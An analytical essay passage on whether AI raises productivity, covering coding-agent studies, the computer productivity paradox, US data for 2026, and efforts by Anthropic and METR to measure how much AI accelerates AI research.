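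A more serious problem is that the data stop before the newest agents. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, and the GitHub study includes only people who adopted a tool by December 2025. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues attribute this rise to better models rather than to users' practice with the tool. They expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if AI takes over more of the later stages of development.

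He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software firm that has already handed much of its reviewing to AI. In June 2025 its chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. After adjusting for other changes at the company each month, the researchers put the gain from AI at a factor of about 1.5. The firm set no limits on spending for AI tools, and the researchers regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

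Pull requests at the firm tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so pull requests per reviewer doubled. The firm kept up by letting more of them skip human review. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI-written changes that people did review took about 20% longer to merge than comparable ones, which agrees with Chen and Stratton's finding.

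The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so there was no sudden collapse in quality. But He and colleagues note that counting reversals misses many defects and anything that makes code harder to maintain. Automated reviewers may also miss the same problems as the agents they check. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that the two often come from the same provider.

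The study shows that a firm can get past the review bottleneck, but not that finished work doubled, because the researchers had no issue-tracker data. Developers also had a target to meet. The researchers argue that developers did not split the same work into more pull requests, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. That evidence is weaker if agents use more lines for the same job. Pull requests for bug fixes also grew faster than those for features, and some of the fixes may have repaired the agents' own mistakes.

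Google's DORA programme studies what happens after code is merged. Scientific American reports that 90% of the nearly 5,000 people in DORA's 2025 survey used AI at work, and over 80% said it had made them more productive. In DORA's 2024 report, greater use of AI was associated with slightly lower delivery throughput and less stable releases. A year later, greater use was associated with higher throughput, but still with less stable releases. These are only associations between survey answers.

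A count of releases includes the ones that fail, so it can overstate the gain in delivered software when releases become less stable. If a team goes from 100 releases a year to 120 and its failure rate rises from 5% to 8%, successful releases rise by 16% instead of 20%, and failures nearly double.

Finished software may also take longer to appear than code, just as the returns to earlier technologies took time to appear. In the GitHub study, the gain in commits was immediate after adoption, while the gain in releases built up gradually. Demirer and colleagues followed developers for 30 weeks. If a team began a product with an agent in the autumn of 2025 and needed a year to finish it, the product would not yet count as a release in their data, or as a completed project in Chen and Stratton's.

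## The computer productivity paradox and its explanations

Long before coding agents existed, economists puzzled over the delay between buying a technology and seeing its results. By the 1980s American businesses had been buying computers for decades, yet measured productivity was growing slowly. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." His remark became known as the Solow paradox.

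The statistics include two kinds of productivity. *Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs together, including machines, buildings and software. If a bakery gives each baker a second oven and she bakes 20% more bread an hour, labour productivity rises by 20%. TFP rises only if the extra oven would not normally account for all the extra bread. Leaving aside changes in workers' skills and in how intensively firms use their equipment:

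growth in output per hour = TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

If capital earns a third of national income, a 6% rise in capital per hour worked (capital deepening) raises output per hour by 2% without any gain in total factor productivity.

US labour productivity grew 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. Between the same two periods, annual growth in total factor productivity (TFP) fell from 2.2% to 0.3%.

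Brynjolfsson (1993), in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*, doubted that computers could have had much effect on national figures. The country's computer equipment was worth about 10% of a year's output, so a 20% return on it would have raised output by 2%. Businesses had taken about 30 years to accumulate the equipment, so it would have added less than 0.07 percentage points a year to growth, and its effect would have been hard to detect whether the return was good or poor. Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed the common explanations, including the same point that computers were a small share of the capital stock and so were not "everywhere" in an economic sense.

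### Brynjolfsson's four explanations

This arithmetic doesn't explain why studies of individual firms and industries also found so little benefit from computers. One study of 60 business units estimated that computers had added approximately nothing to output. Another, which covered all American manufacturing, found that an extra dollar spent on computers returned about 80 cents. Brynjolfsson sorted the proposed explanations into four groups, which lead to different predictions.

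| Explanation | Firms that buy computers | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| Mismeasurement | Gain, partly in ways their accounts miss | Gains, but the statistics miss them |
| Delay | Pay first and gain years later | Gains later |
| Redistribution | Gain at their rivals' expense | Never gains |
| Mismanagement | Don't gain on average | Doesn't gain unless management improves |

Better data soon changed the results for firms. In *Paradox Lost?* (1996), first circulated as *New Evidence on the Returns to Information Systems*, Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt used data on 367 large firms from 1987 to 1991. They found that each extra dollar of computer capital was associated with about 81 cents of extra output a year, before depreciation. Some of that return may not have been an effect of computers, because successful firms may have bought more of them.

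In 1993, Brynjolfsson favoured **mismeasurement** as the explanation. Statisticians estimate real output by adjusting sales for price changes, and they struggle to value quality, variety and convenience. If the billing company adds its invoice download without charging for it, customers are better off but measured output doesn't change. Cash machines could even lower banks' measured productivity, because people wrote fewer cheques. Two economists' corrections for practices like these in finance, insurance and property added 2.3% a year to the sector's measured productivity between 1973 and 1987.

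Statistics miss some of the benefits of computers, but mismeasurement can explain a slowdown in productivity growth only if the errors grow. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf tested this in 2016 for the later slowdown that began around 2004. They found that errors in measuring computer equipment had hidden more growth before 2004 than after it, so correcting them made the measured slowdown larger.

If **delay** explains the paradox, the same investment should show larger returns as time passes. Brynjolfsson and Hitt tested this in *Computing Productivity* (2003) with 527 large firms. Over one year, computers contributed about as much as they cost. Over five to seven years, the contribution was up to five times as large. They attributed the difference to slow and costly changes in how firms organised their work. This is better evidence for delay than the national figures, because the study followed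 the firms that made the investment.

High returns to individual firms don't rule out **redistribution**. A company that uses its computers to win a rival's customers earns a real return, even if the two companies together sell no more than before. Only national data can show that redistribution isn't the whole explanation, and national productivity did grow faster in the late 1990s.

The 81-cent return is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the **mismanagement** explanation, in which computers were a waste of money on average. It is easier to reconcile with a weaker version, in which only some firms managed them badly. In an early study of 138 medical supply wholesalers, heavy users of computers tended to perform either very well or very badly. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen's *Americans Do IT Better* (2012) later found that sites in Britain owned by American multinationals got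 more out of information technology than sites owned by other multinationals, and linked the difference to management practices.

### The electric motor

The economic historian Paul David gave the delay explanation its best-known precedent in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. The machines that needed the most power had to stand near the shaft, regardless of the order of the work. Many early buyers of electric motors replaced the engine but kept the shafts, which saved them relatively little.

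The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and built new factories around the flow of work. This took about twenty years, according to Brynjolfsson's summary of David's argument. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery in 1899 and reached half about two decades later.

A software team that gives its developers agents but leaves the rest of its process alone is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the central drive shaft. Human code review is the equivalent of that shaft. The firm studied by He and colleagues, where AI took over much of the reviewing, has started to reorganize its process.

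The comparison with electricity gives little guidance on how long the delay should be, because almost any delay can look normal depending on the starting date. In a speech published by the San Francisco Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, its president, Mary Daly, counted nearly 100 years from Michael Faraday's work on electric current to electricity's effect on productivity. Counting from the dynamo, which Econlib (2007) dates to 1866, makes the delay much shorter, and counting from the first factories with electric motors makes it shorter still.

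### The revival of the late 1990s

Productivity growth picked up about eight years after Solow's remark. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, used a longer version of the equation above to divide the growth in output per hour among its sources. Labour productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster in the second half of the 1990s than in the first, and they attributed about two-thirds of that rise to information technology, including both businesses' use of it and efficiency gains in making computers. Businesses were also investing far more in information technology by then. Bakos (1998), in *The Productivity Payoff of Computers*, cites estimates that it made up 30% of new capital investment.

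Robert Gordon doubted that the revival was broad. In *Does the "New Economy" Measure Up to the Great Inventions of the Past?* (2000), he argued that it came from the business cycle and from the manufacture of durable goods, above all computers. He found no lasting acceleration in the other 88% of the economy. If he was right, the use of computers had done little to speed up productivity growth there.

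Later data supported his view of how long the revival would last more than his view of its cause. Growth stayed high after the technology crash of 2000 and the recession that followed, so the revival is hard to explain as a business-cycle boom. Growth slowed after 2004. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, puts growth in output per hour at 3.3% a year from 1996 to 2004 and 1.5% from 2005 to 2022. Even so, after nine years at the higher rate, output per hour was about 17% higher than it would have been at the lower rate.

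Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014), in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, found little sign that productivity grew faster after the late 1990s in manufacturing industries that used computers heavily than in others. Where output per worker did rise faster, output had fallen and employment had fallen further. This fits poorly with the expectation that the gains from computers keep growing as firms learn to use them.

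### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later combined delay and mismeasurement in one model, the productivity J-curve. As Syverson (2026) explains it, a firm that adopts a major new technology has to train its staff and redesign its work. If the same employees put up an office building, national accounts would count it as output, but they don't count a redesigned organisation, so measured productivity falls below its true level. Later the firm uses its better organisation to produce more. The accounts don't count the organisation as an input either, so measured TFP rises above its true level.

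Suppose a company has 100 workers, who make 100 units a year. It takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign the work around AI, and so loses ten units of output. Afterwards, all 100 work in production and make 104 units a year. Suppose also that keeping the redesign up to date, plus the return the company could have earned on another investment, comes to three units a year.

| Year | Measured output | Measured productivity | Productivity with the redesign counted |
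|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 1.00 | 100/100 = 1.00 |
| During the redesign | 90 | 0.90 | (90 + 10)/100 = 1.00 |
| After | 104 | 1.04 | 104/(100 + 3) = 1.01 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 16%, while true productivity rises by 1%. The measured series first understates growth and then overstates it, so an economist who dismisses the dip as an accounting error should discount the later boom for the same reason.

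Uncounted investment may also explain part of the 81-cent return. If firms spent another four dollars on training and reorganisation for each dollar of computers, they earned 81 cents on five dollars, or about 16%.

Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, reports the three economists' estimate that counting such investment in computers and software would put the level of TFP 15.9% above the official one. They had no direct record of the investment, so they inferred it from how highly the stock market valued firms that spent on these technologies. The estimate is too high if investors were overoptimistic or if the firms' value came from market power. The same method would be risky to use on AI while share prices depend so heavily on expectations about it.

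### What the precedent allows for AI

The history of computers shows that firms can make real gains while national productivity stays flat. But it doesn't show that such gains always exist when productivity is flat, because economists chose computers and electricity as examples after the benefits of both were clear. In the 1980s, sellers of CASE (computer-aided software engineering) tools could also have argued that the gains would take time, but no productivity boom followed.

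The J-curve can't separate the two cases in advance. If the redesign in the example had failed, the company would still have measured 0.90 during that year, then returned to 1.00 instead of rising to 1.04. Syverson says that for earlier technologies, productivity could have looked too low for well over a decade. If a supporter allows AI that long without naming an earlier sign of success, nobody can check the claim in time to use it.

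Researchers could test the delay explanation sooner. If it is right, firms that adopted agents in 2025 and then retrained their staff and changed their review process should pull ahead of similar firms that did neither. If they were still level after five to seven years, the period over which Brynjolfsson and Hitt saw returns multiply, that would be strong evidence against delay. It would also be strong evidence against delay if a firm had finished reorganising, had everyone back at their normal work and still produced no more than before. At the national level, if firms cut back their spending on reorganisation and productivity stays flat, the J-curve gives no reason to expect a later rise.

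Some early evidence from firms is favourable. Babina and colleagues found that firms which increased their investment in AI had about one percentage point more productivity growth a year from 2018 to 2024 (reported in Long, 2026, *Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point*). Most of that period came before generative AI spread, and growing firms may have invested more in AI because they had more money.

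*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American executives, who perceived larger gains than their firms' figures showed. The gap could arise because the benefits had not yet reached revenue, or because the executives overestimated them, as Becker's developers did. The executives' gains came mainly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. Any customers the firms won from competitors would add nothing to the national total.

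### Whether AI should take less time

People have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. They found that 39% of working-age Americans were using generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT.

Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary with who is surveyed. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports Census data showing that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey from about the same time of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, which found that 69% of businesses used it. Most firms are small, which probably lowers the Census figure. Baslandze and colleagues call adoption widespread but shallow,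 so neither figure means that firms have reorganised their work.

AI is also improving faster than computers did. During the computer boom, the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years, or grew about 40% a year. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms alone make AI models three times as efficient each year. Transistor counts and algorithmic efficiency are different measures, but the difference in pace is large.

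Rapid improvement can also lengthen the delay. Brynjolfsson noted in 1993 that computers changed so quickly that good practices had little time to spread before new systems replaced the old ones. A company that retrained its developers for autocomplete in 2023 had to retrain them for agents in 2025. Companies then pay to reorganise again before they have recovered the cost of the previous round, and some managers may sensibly wait for the next model.

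On balance, AI's faster spread should shorten the delay before gains appear. Developers and managers can use a new model on the computers they already own, whereas manufacturers had to wait for new factories. So the delay explanation becomes less convincing with each year without clear gains.

### The American economy in 2026

US labour productivity grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures vary a lot, and growth over the full year to that quarter was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) had calculated the same average annual growth for the period since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. Productivity is therefore growing faster than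 in the 2010s, but growth in the past year, when agents spread most widely, was no faster than the average since 2019.

Syverson thinks the timing counts against AI alone having started the current acceleration in productivity growth. It began in mid-2022, when AI investment was still small, and Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses more often after the pandemic. He adds that AI could be contributing by now even if something else started the acceleration. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board likewise judge that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that most of the pickup came before generative AI spread.

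TFP gives less reason for optimism than labour productivity. Li puts growth in output per hour at 2.5% a year since early 2023, but attributes 1.3 points of it to capital deepening (more equipment per worker) and more intensive use of people and equipment. Only 0.7 points came from TFP, which reflects how efficiently firms use labour and capital. That is slightly more than the 0.5 points of 2005–2022 and far below the 2 points of the computer boom.

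The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy has moved into a period of sustained fast growth. At the end of 2025, the estimate was 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on TFP. When the bank's economists ran the model on data only up to 1997, the result was also inconclusive, even though the 1990s boom was already under way, and labour productivity again gave the higher estimate. But a short-lived rise driven by investment could produce the same results, so the resemblance is only weak evidence of another boom.

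If AI were responsible, productivity should be improving most in the industries that use it most. Syverson found a positive relationship between AI use and productivity improvement across industries, but it was weak enough to be due to chance. The relationship more than doubles if he leaves out retail, where productivity accelerated despite little use of AI, though he admits that dropping an industry because it doesn't fit is risky. Li found that professional services contributed more to national growth than before the pandemic, while information, finance and education did not.

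Newer data for the information sector look stronger. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker rose by 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, compared with an average of 7.7% a year since 2010. The sector includes data centres, which need a lot of expensive equipment and few staff, so capital deepening may account for some of the rise. The sector also employs only 1.8% of workers, so the extra six points, weighted by that share, add about 0.1 percentage points to national growth.

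Economists still disagree about these figures. In March, Imas thought that upward revisions to the data showed the first signs of gains from AI, and wrote that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, had come to agree. In a July interview with the Chinese journalist 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, Furman said AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Growth of 2.1% a year instead of 1.5% adds about 4.3 points to productivity by mid-2026, so by his estimate AI accounts for roughly an eighth of the improvement.

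Furman also divided firms into three groups. Some have become less productive because they pay people to work out how to use AI, as the J-curve predicts. Most have not really begun to use it, and perhaps 10% have made large gains. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same journalist that TFP had not driven growth in 2024 and 2025, and that by his calculation it was falling in 2026. He spoke before the strong third quarter.

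These national figures cannot show how much AI helps software developers, because computer and mathematical occupations earn only about 2% of national output. If everyone in them finished 12% more work, Chen and Stratton's upper limit for agents, the labour saved would be worth about 0.2% of national output. Even if AI doubled their output, the saving would be only about 1%, which would add a third of a percentage point to annual growth if spread over three years. By comparison, the annualised growth rate in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.5 points above the rate for the full year.

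## Measuring acceleration inside AI companies

The companies that build AI also use it to build the next version. *Autonomy Threat Models*, an outline of Anthropic's risk categories, describes the danger as a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development and capabilities rise fast enough to be destabilising. Anthropic has therefore tied part of its safety policy to how much AI accelerates its own research. It also holds nearly all the data needed to check that acceleration. It has a reason to want a high estimate, because large gains help it sell a coding agent, but also a reason to want a low one, because a large enough acceleration triggers its policy.

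### The threshold

Under version 3.1 of the policy, AI could meet the threshold by replacing a whole staff of research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by dramatically accelerating AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic has since changed the wording, a revision listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July as two conditions:

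1. Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
2. The automation of research by AI is a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it announced that it had. The company said it based this on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because an expected doubling is enough, but outsiders can't test that forecast until the future models exist.

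### Code counts and staff polls

Anthropic's figures on its own staff run from March to October 2026 and use several units.

| Quantity | Figure | Period | Compared with | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of merged code per engineer per day | 8x | April–June | 2024 | *When AI builds itself* |
| Code contributed per engineer per day | Over 45x | July–September | 2024 | October securities filing |
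| Share of merged code written by Claude | Over 80% | May | Low single digits before February 2025 | *When AI builds itself* |
| Share of code contributions written by Claude | Over 90% | September | – | October securities filing |
| Employees' median estimate of their gain in output | About 4x | March | Work without AI | Internal poll of 130 staff |
| Employees' average estimate of their gain in speed | About 12x | October | Work without AI | Slack polls described by METR |

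The two code counts share a baseline year but may not measure the same thing. "Contributed" code might include changes that never merged, and the filing may define an engineer differently. Kwa explains that the eightfold figure is an average over everyone who wrote any code in the previous twelve months, so it falls when salespeople try coding and rises when occasional contributors stop.

The jump between the figures is also suspiciously large. Kwa puts code per person at 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. If the filing continues the same series, code per engineer grew more than 5.6-fold in three months, after growing 1.4-fold in the previous three. A much better model or a new way of counting could have caused that. Evaluators shouldn't draw a trend through the last two quarters until Anthropic publishes figures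 for both under the same definition.

The essay uses two baselines for its eightfold figure, comparing 2026 with 2021–2025 in the opening but with 2024 in the body. Anthropic found that output per engineer was flat until 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so including 2025 raises the baseline and makes eightfold a slightly stronger claim.

The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of how much more work gets done. If engineers type as much code by hand as they did in 2024, Claude's share is 87.5% when total output is eight times its 2024 level and 97.8% when it is 45 times that level. Shares of "over 80%" and "over 90%" fit these figures, but they would also fit a company where Claude had replaced typing without increasing output.

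The polls ask people to imagine their work without AI, which the developers in METR's first trial did badly. The polls also summarize their answers differently. An earlier survey of Anthropic's heavy users had a median of 2x but a mean above 3x, because a few very high answers pulled up the mean. The 12x figure is an average, and Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that staff answered with emoji reactions. METR treated the figure as very loose evidence.

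### The survey behind the February risk report

Anthropic has also relied on a staff survey for a safety decision. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored near the maximum on most of the company's autonomy tests, so the tests could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. Anthropic surveyed 16 employees instead. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

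METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised both the questions and the follow-up. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%", so if all 16 had believed there was a 40% chance, the survey would have recorded a unanimous "unlikely", even though 40% is not a very low risk. The survey also described itself as one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see", which could steer people towards low answers.

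Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify but did not do the same with employees who might have answered too low, so it could correct mistakes in only one direction. The company then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

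METR also objected that AI can greatly accelerate research without replacing any researcher, a problem that better questions would not have fixed. If AI wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the direction, survey participants could still answer no. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of METR's own tests and the months the model had been public without a credible report of it automating a dangerous field. It recommended an answer option below 1%, neutral wording, more participants, and earlier indicators such as the efficiency of the company's algorithms.

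### From eight times the code to research output

Kwa tried to get from lines of code to research with a production function, an equation that relates what goes into work to the value that comes out. In the simplest version, called Cobb–Douglas,

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. If code rises by a factor *M* and other work stays the same, research output rises by *M*^β. With *M* = 8 this gives 8^0.5, or 2.83. The choice of β matters a good deal: 40% gives 2.3 and 60% gives 3.5.

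The result is a *serial* uplift, meaning that each researcher achieves as much as if she did everything, including thinking and reading, 2.83 times as fast. Hiring 2.83 times as many researchers would normally achieve less, because they have to coordinate.

Cobb–Douglas assumes that researchers keep spending half their time on code. In practice they might move to other work because coding no longer holds them up, or code all day because it has become so productive. The constant-elasticity version allows for both:

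*U* = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)), with *M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1)

*U* is the rise in research output, *g* is how many times more productive an hour of coding has become, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. Kwa knows *M* but not *g*, so for each σ he finds the *g* that would produce eight times the code. The last column comes from solving the same equations for 45 times the code.

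| σ | Coding speed-up behind 8x code | Share of time then spent coding | Research output at 8x code | Research output at 45x code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 | 16.0 |

When researchers produce eight times as much code, σ hardly matters. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time away from coding, so only a huge speed-up could produce that much code, and it would also free a lot of time for other work. Researchers code nearly all day if code is a good substitute, so a modest speed-up is enough. The two effects cancel when *M* is about 7.4, and Kwa calls it a coincidence that Anthropic's figure was so close.

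With 45 times as much code, the cancellation no longer occurs, and the answer ranges from 3.7 to 16. The larger figure in the filing would therefore be less informative about research, even if code were counted the same way.

Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divide their time. If they still spend about half their time coding, σ is near 1. Kwa considers values below 0.5 unlikely, because they would mean that researchers code more than 23 times as fast while spending less than 17% of their time coding.

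### Wordier and less valuable code

All of this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was in 2024. Kwa first relaxed this assumption by dividing coding into low-stakes and high-stakes work, with AI helping much more with low-stakes work. In one example, AI makes low-stakes coding 27 times as fast but high-stakes coding only three times as fast. Research output would then rise by a factor of 2.3 if low-stakes work took 30% of coding time before AI, or 2.7 if it took 90%.

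Kwa then adjusted for AI's tendency to write more lines of code than developers would for the same work. Ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial had completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. Kwa's central estimate, which he calls "sketchy", is 1.83. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much code after the adjustment. Under the Cobb–Douglas model, that means 2.1 times the research output, while the model with two kinds of code gives 1.84 to 2.08.

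Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for much more than a factor of two. Claude already wrote most of the company's code when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and later models did not seem much wordier, so the rise from 2.5 to 8 times should be mostly real. He concedes that researchers who no longer have time to read the code might let it bloat.

Some of the new code may also do little for research. A reader of Kwa's note said they now test product ideas faster but find good ones about as often as before. If Anthropic's researchers have the same experience, running more experiments will not lead to proportionally more discoveries.

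Others at METR disagree about how much to trust the calculation. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, accepted that researchers might be working twice as fast but thought Kwa had changed his mind too much because of a single measure. Rush argued that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy, and half of what remains after adjusting for that is nearly worthless, there is only about 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's formula converts that to 1.6 times the research output. Rush was also more worried than Kwa about who counts as a contributor.

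AI's help with other work would push the estimate up again. If AI makes everything besides coding 1.3 times as fast, the original estimate of 2.83 rises to 3.2. Kwa estimates the effect of coding agents alone at about 2.5. Rush seems right to object to the precision of that number, since reasonable guesses about wordy and worthless code can bring it below 2. The calculation still shows that an eightfold rise in code is compatible with a much smaller rise in research.

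### From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic's threshold concerns AI progress, which also depends on computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a formula suggested by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of research = (researchers' speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, researchers who work 2.83 times as fast speed up progress by a factor of 1.77. The estimates that allow for wordiness give a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. Researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of progress. This helps explain how Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI's effect on its progress was "well short of" a doubling, when its staff had estimated a fourfold gain in output a month earlier.

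The threshold does not count growth in computing power, which also speeds up progress. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year. If it grew eightfold over two years while researchers became 3.5 times as fast, then under the formula research would go 5.1 times as fast by the time AI's contribution alone reached a factor of two.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, thinks a doubling of progress requires far more than a 3.5-fold speed-up of researchers. Her argument has three steps:

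1. Capabilities improve because companies train models with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they must more than double their pace to double the total. Suppose they account for 60% of normal progress. Total progress doubles when their contribution rises from 0.6 to 1.6, which is 2.7 times the old pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
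2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes ever more labour. Cotra's rough guess for the speed-up needed by now is tenfold.

Kwa's and Cotra's estimates differ mostly because Kwa's formula leaves out Cotra's first and third steps. If researchers work 3.5 times as fast, the formula gives a doubling. Under Cotra's first two steps, the same speedup makes algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast. If algorithms account for 60% of normal progress, total progress is then only 1.5 times as fast.

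Cotra observes that her tenfold guess is close to the 12x from the Slack polls. This agreement is weak support because the polls asked employees about their own speed, which people tend to overestimate, and because her figure could easily be five or twenty. She describes it as very uncertain.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR started with the models instead. If research is going faster, new models should improve faster, and measuring that improvement doesn't require guessing how long a task would have taken without AI.

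Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

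METR could see scores for models that Anthropic had not released, although it neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. It could place them on the same timeline as public models by using the dates they became available to most employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that this matters because someone who looks only at public models could see steady progress apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting change of pace look more likely.

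The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. If it rose by 10 points a year before and 19 points a year after, the acceleration would be 1.9.

| Basis | Pace since October 2025, relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
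| Alternative analyses | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |

The 95% interval understates the total uncertainty. It covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models, and it assumes that METR modelled the difficulty of the benchmark tasks correctly. According to Brinsa, most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so METR had little statistical reason to prefer 1.9 to the others.

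The figure is lower when all developers' models are included, for which there are two possible explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case it overstates the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The benchmarks also have less room to measure further progress, because the strongest models solve nearly everything in them.

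The choice of baseline can also distort the result. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, an ordinary year would look like an acceleration. In the example, a normal pace of 13 points a year instead of 10 would reduce the ratio from 1.9 to about 1.5. AI was also helping Anthropic's researchers during part of the baseline period, which makes the measured acceleration smaller. The company's policy avoids both problems in principle by using the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, but someone still has to decide which period that was.

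METR based its overall judgement on the index and other evidence, and most of the team agreed with "about twice as fast". The judgement covers well-specified tasks that a program or a clear answer key can grade. It does not establish that models are improving twice as fast at choosing research directions or other work that is hard to score.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

Scores can rise faster for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of capability had accelerated, and traced the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A similar new technique would raise Anthropic's index whether people or AI discovered it.

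METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the largest factor.

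Combining the two estimates, AI alone would make progress roughly 1.7 times as fast as before, because the extra pace is 0.9 of the old pace and 80% of that is 0.72. The same calculation gives about 1.3 times with the estimate of 1.4 for all developers, and about 2.5 times with 2.9, the top of METR's range.

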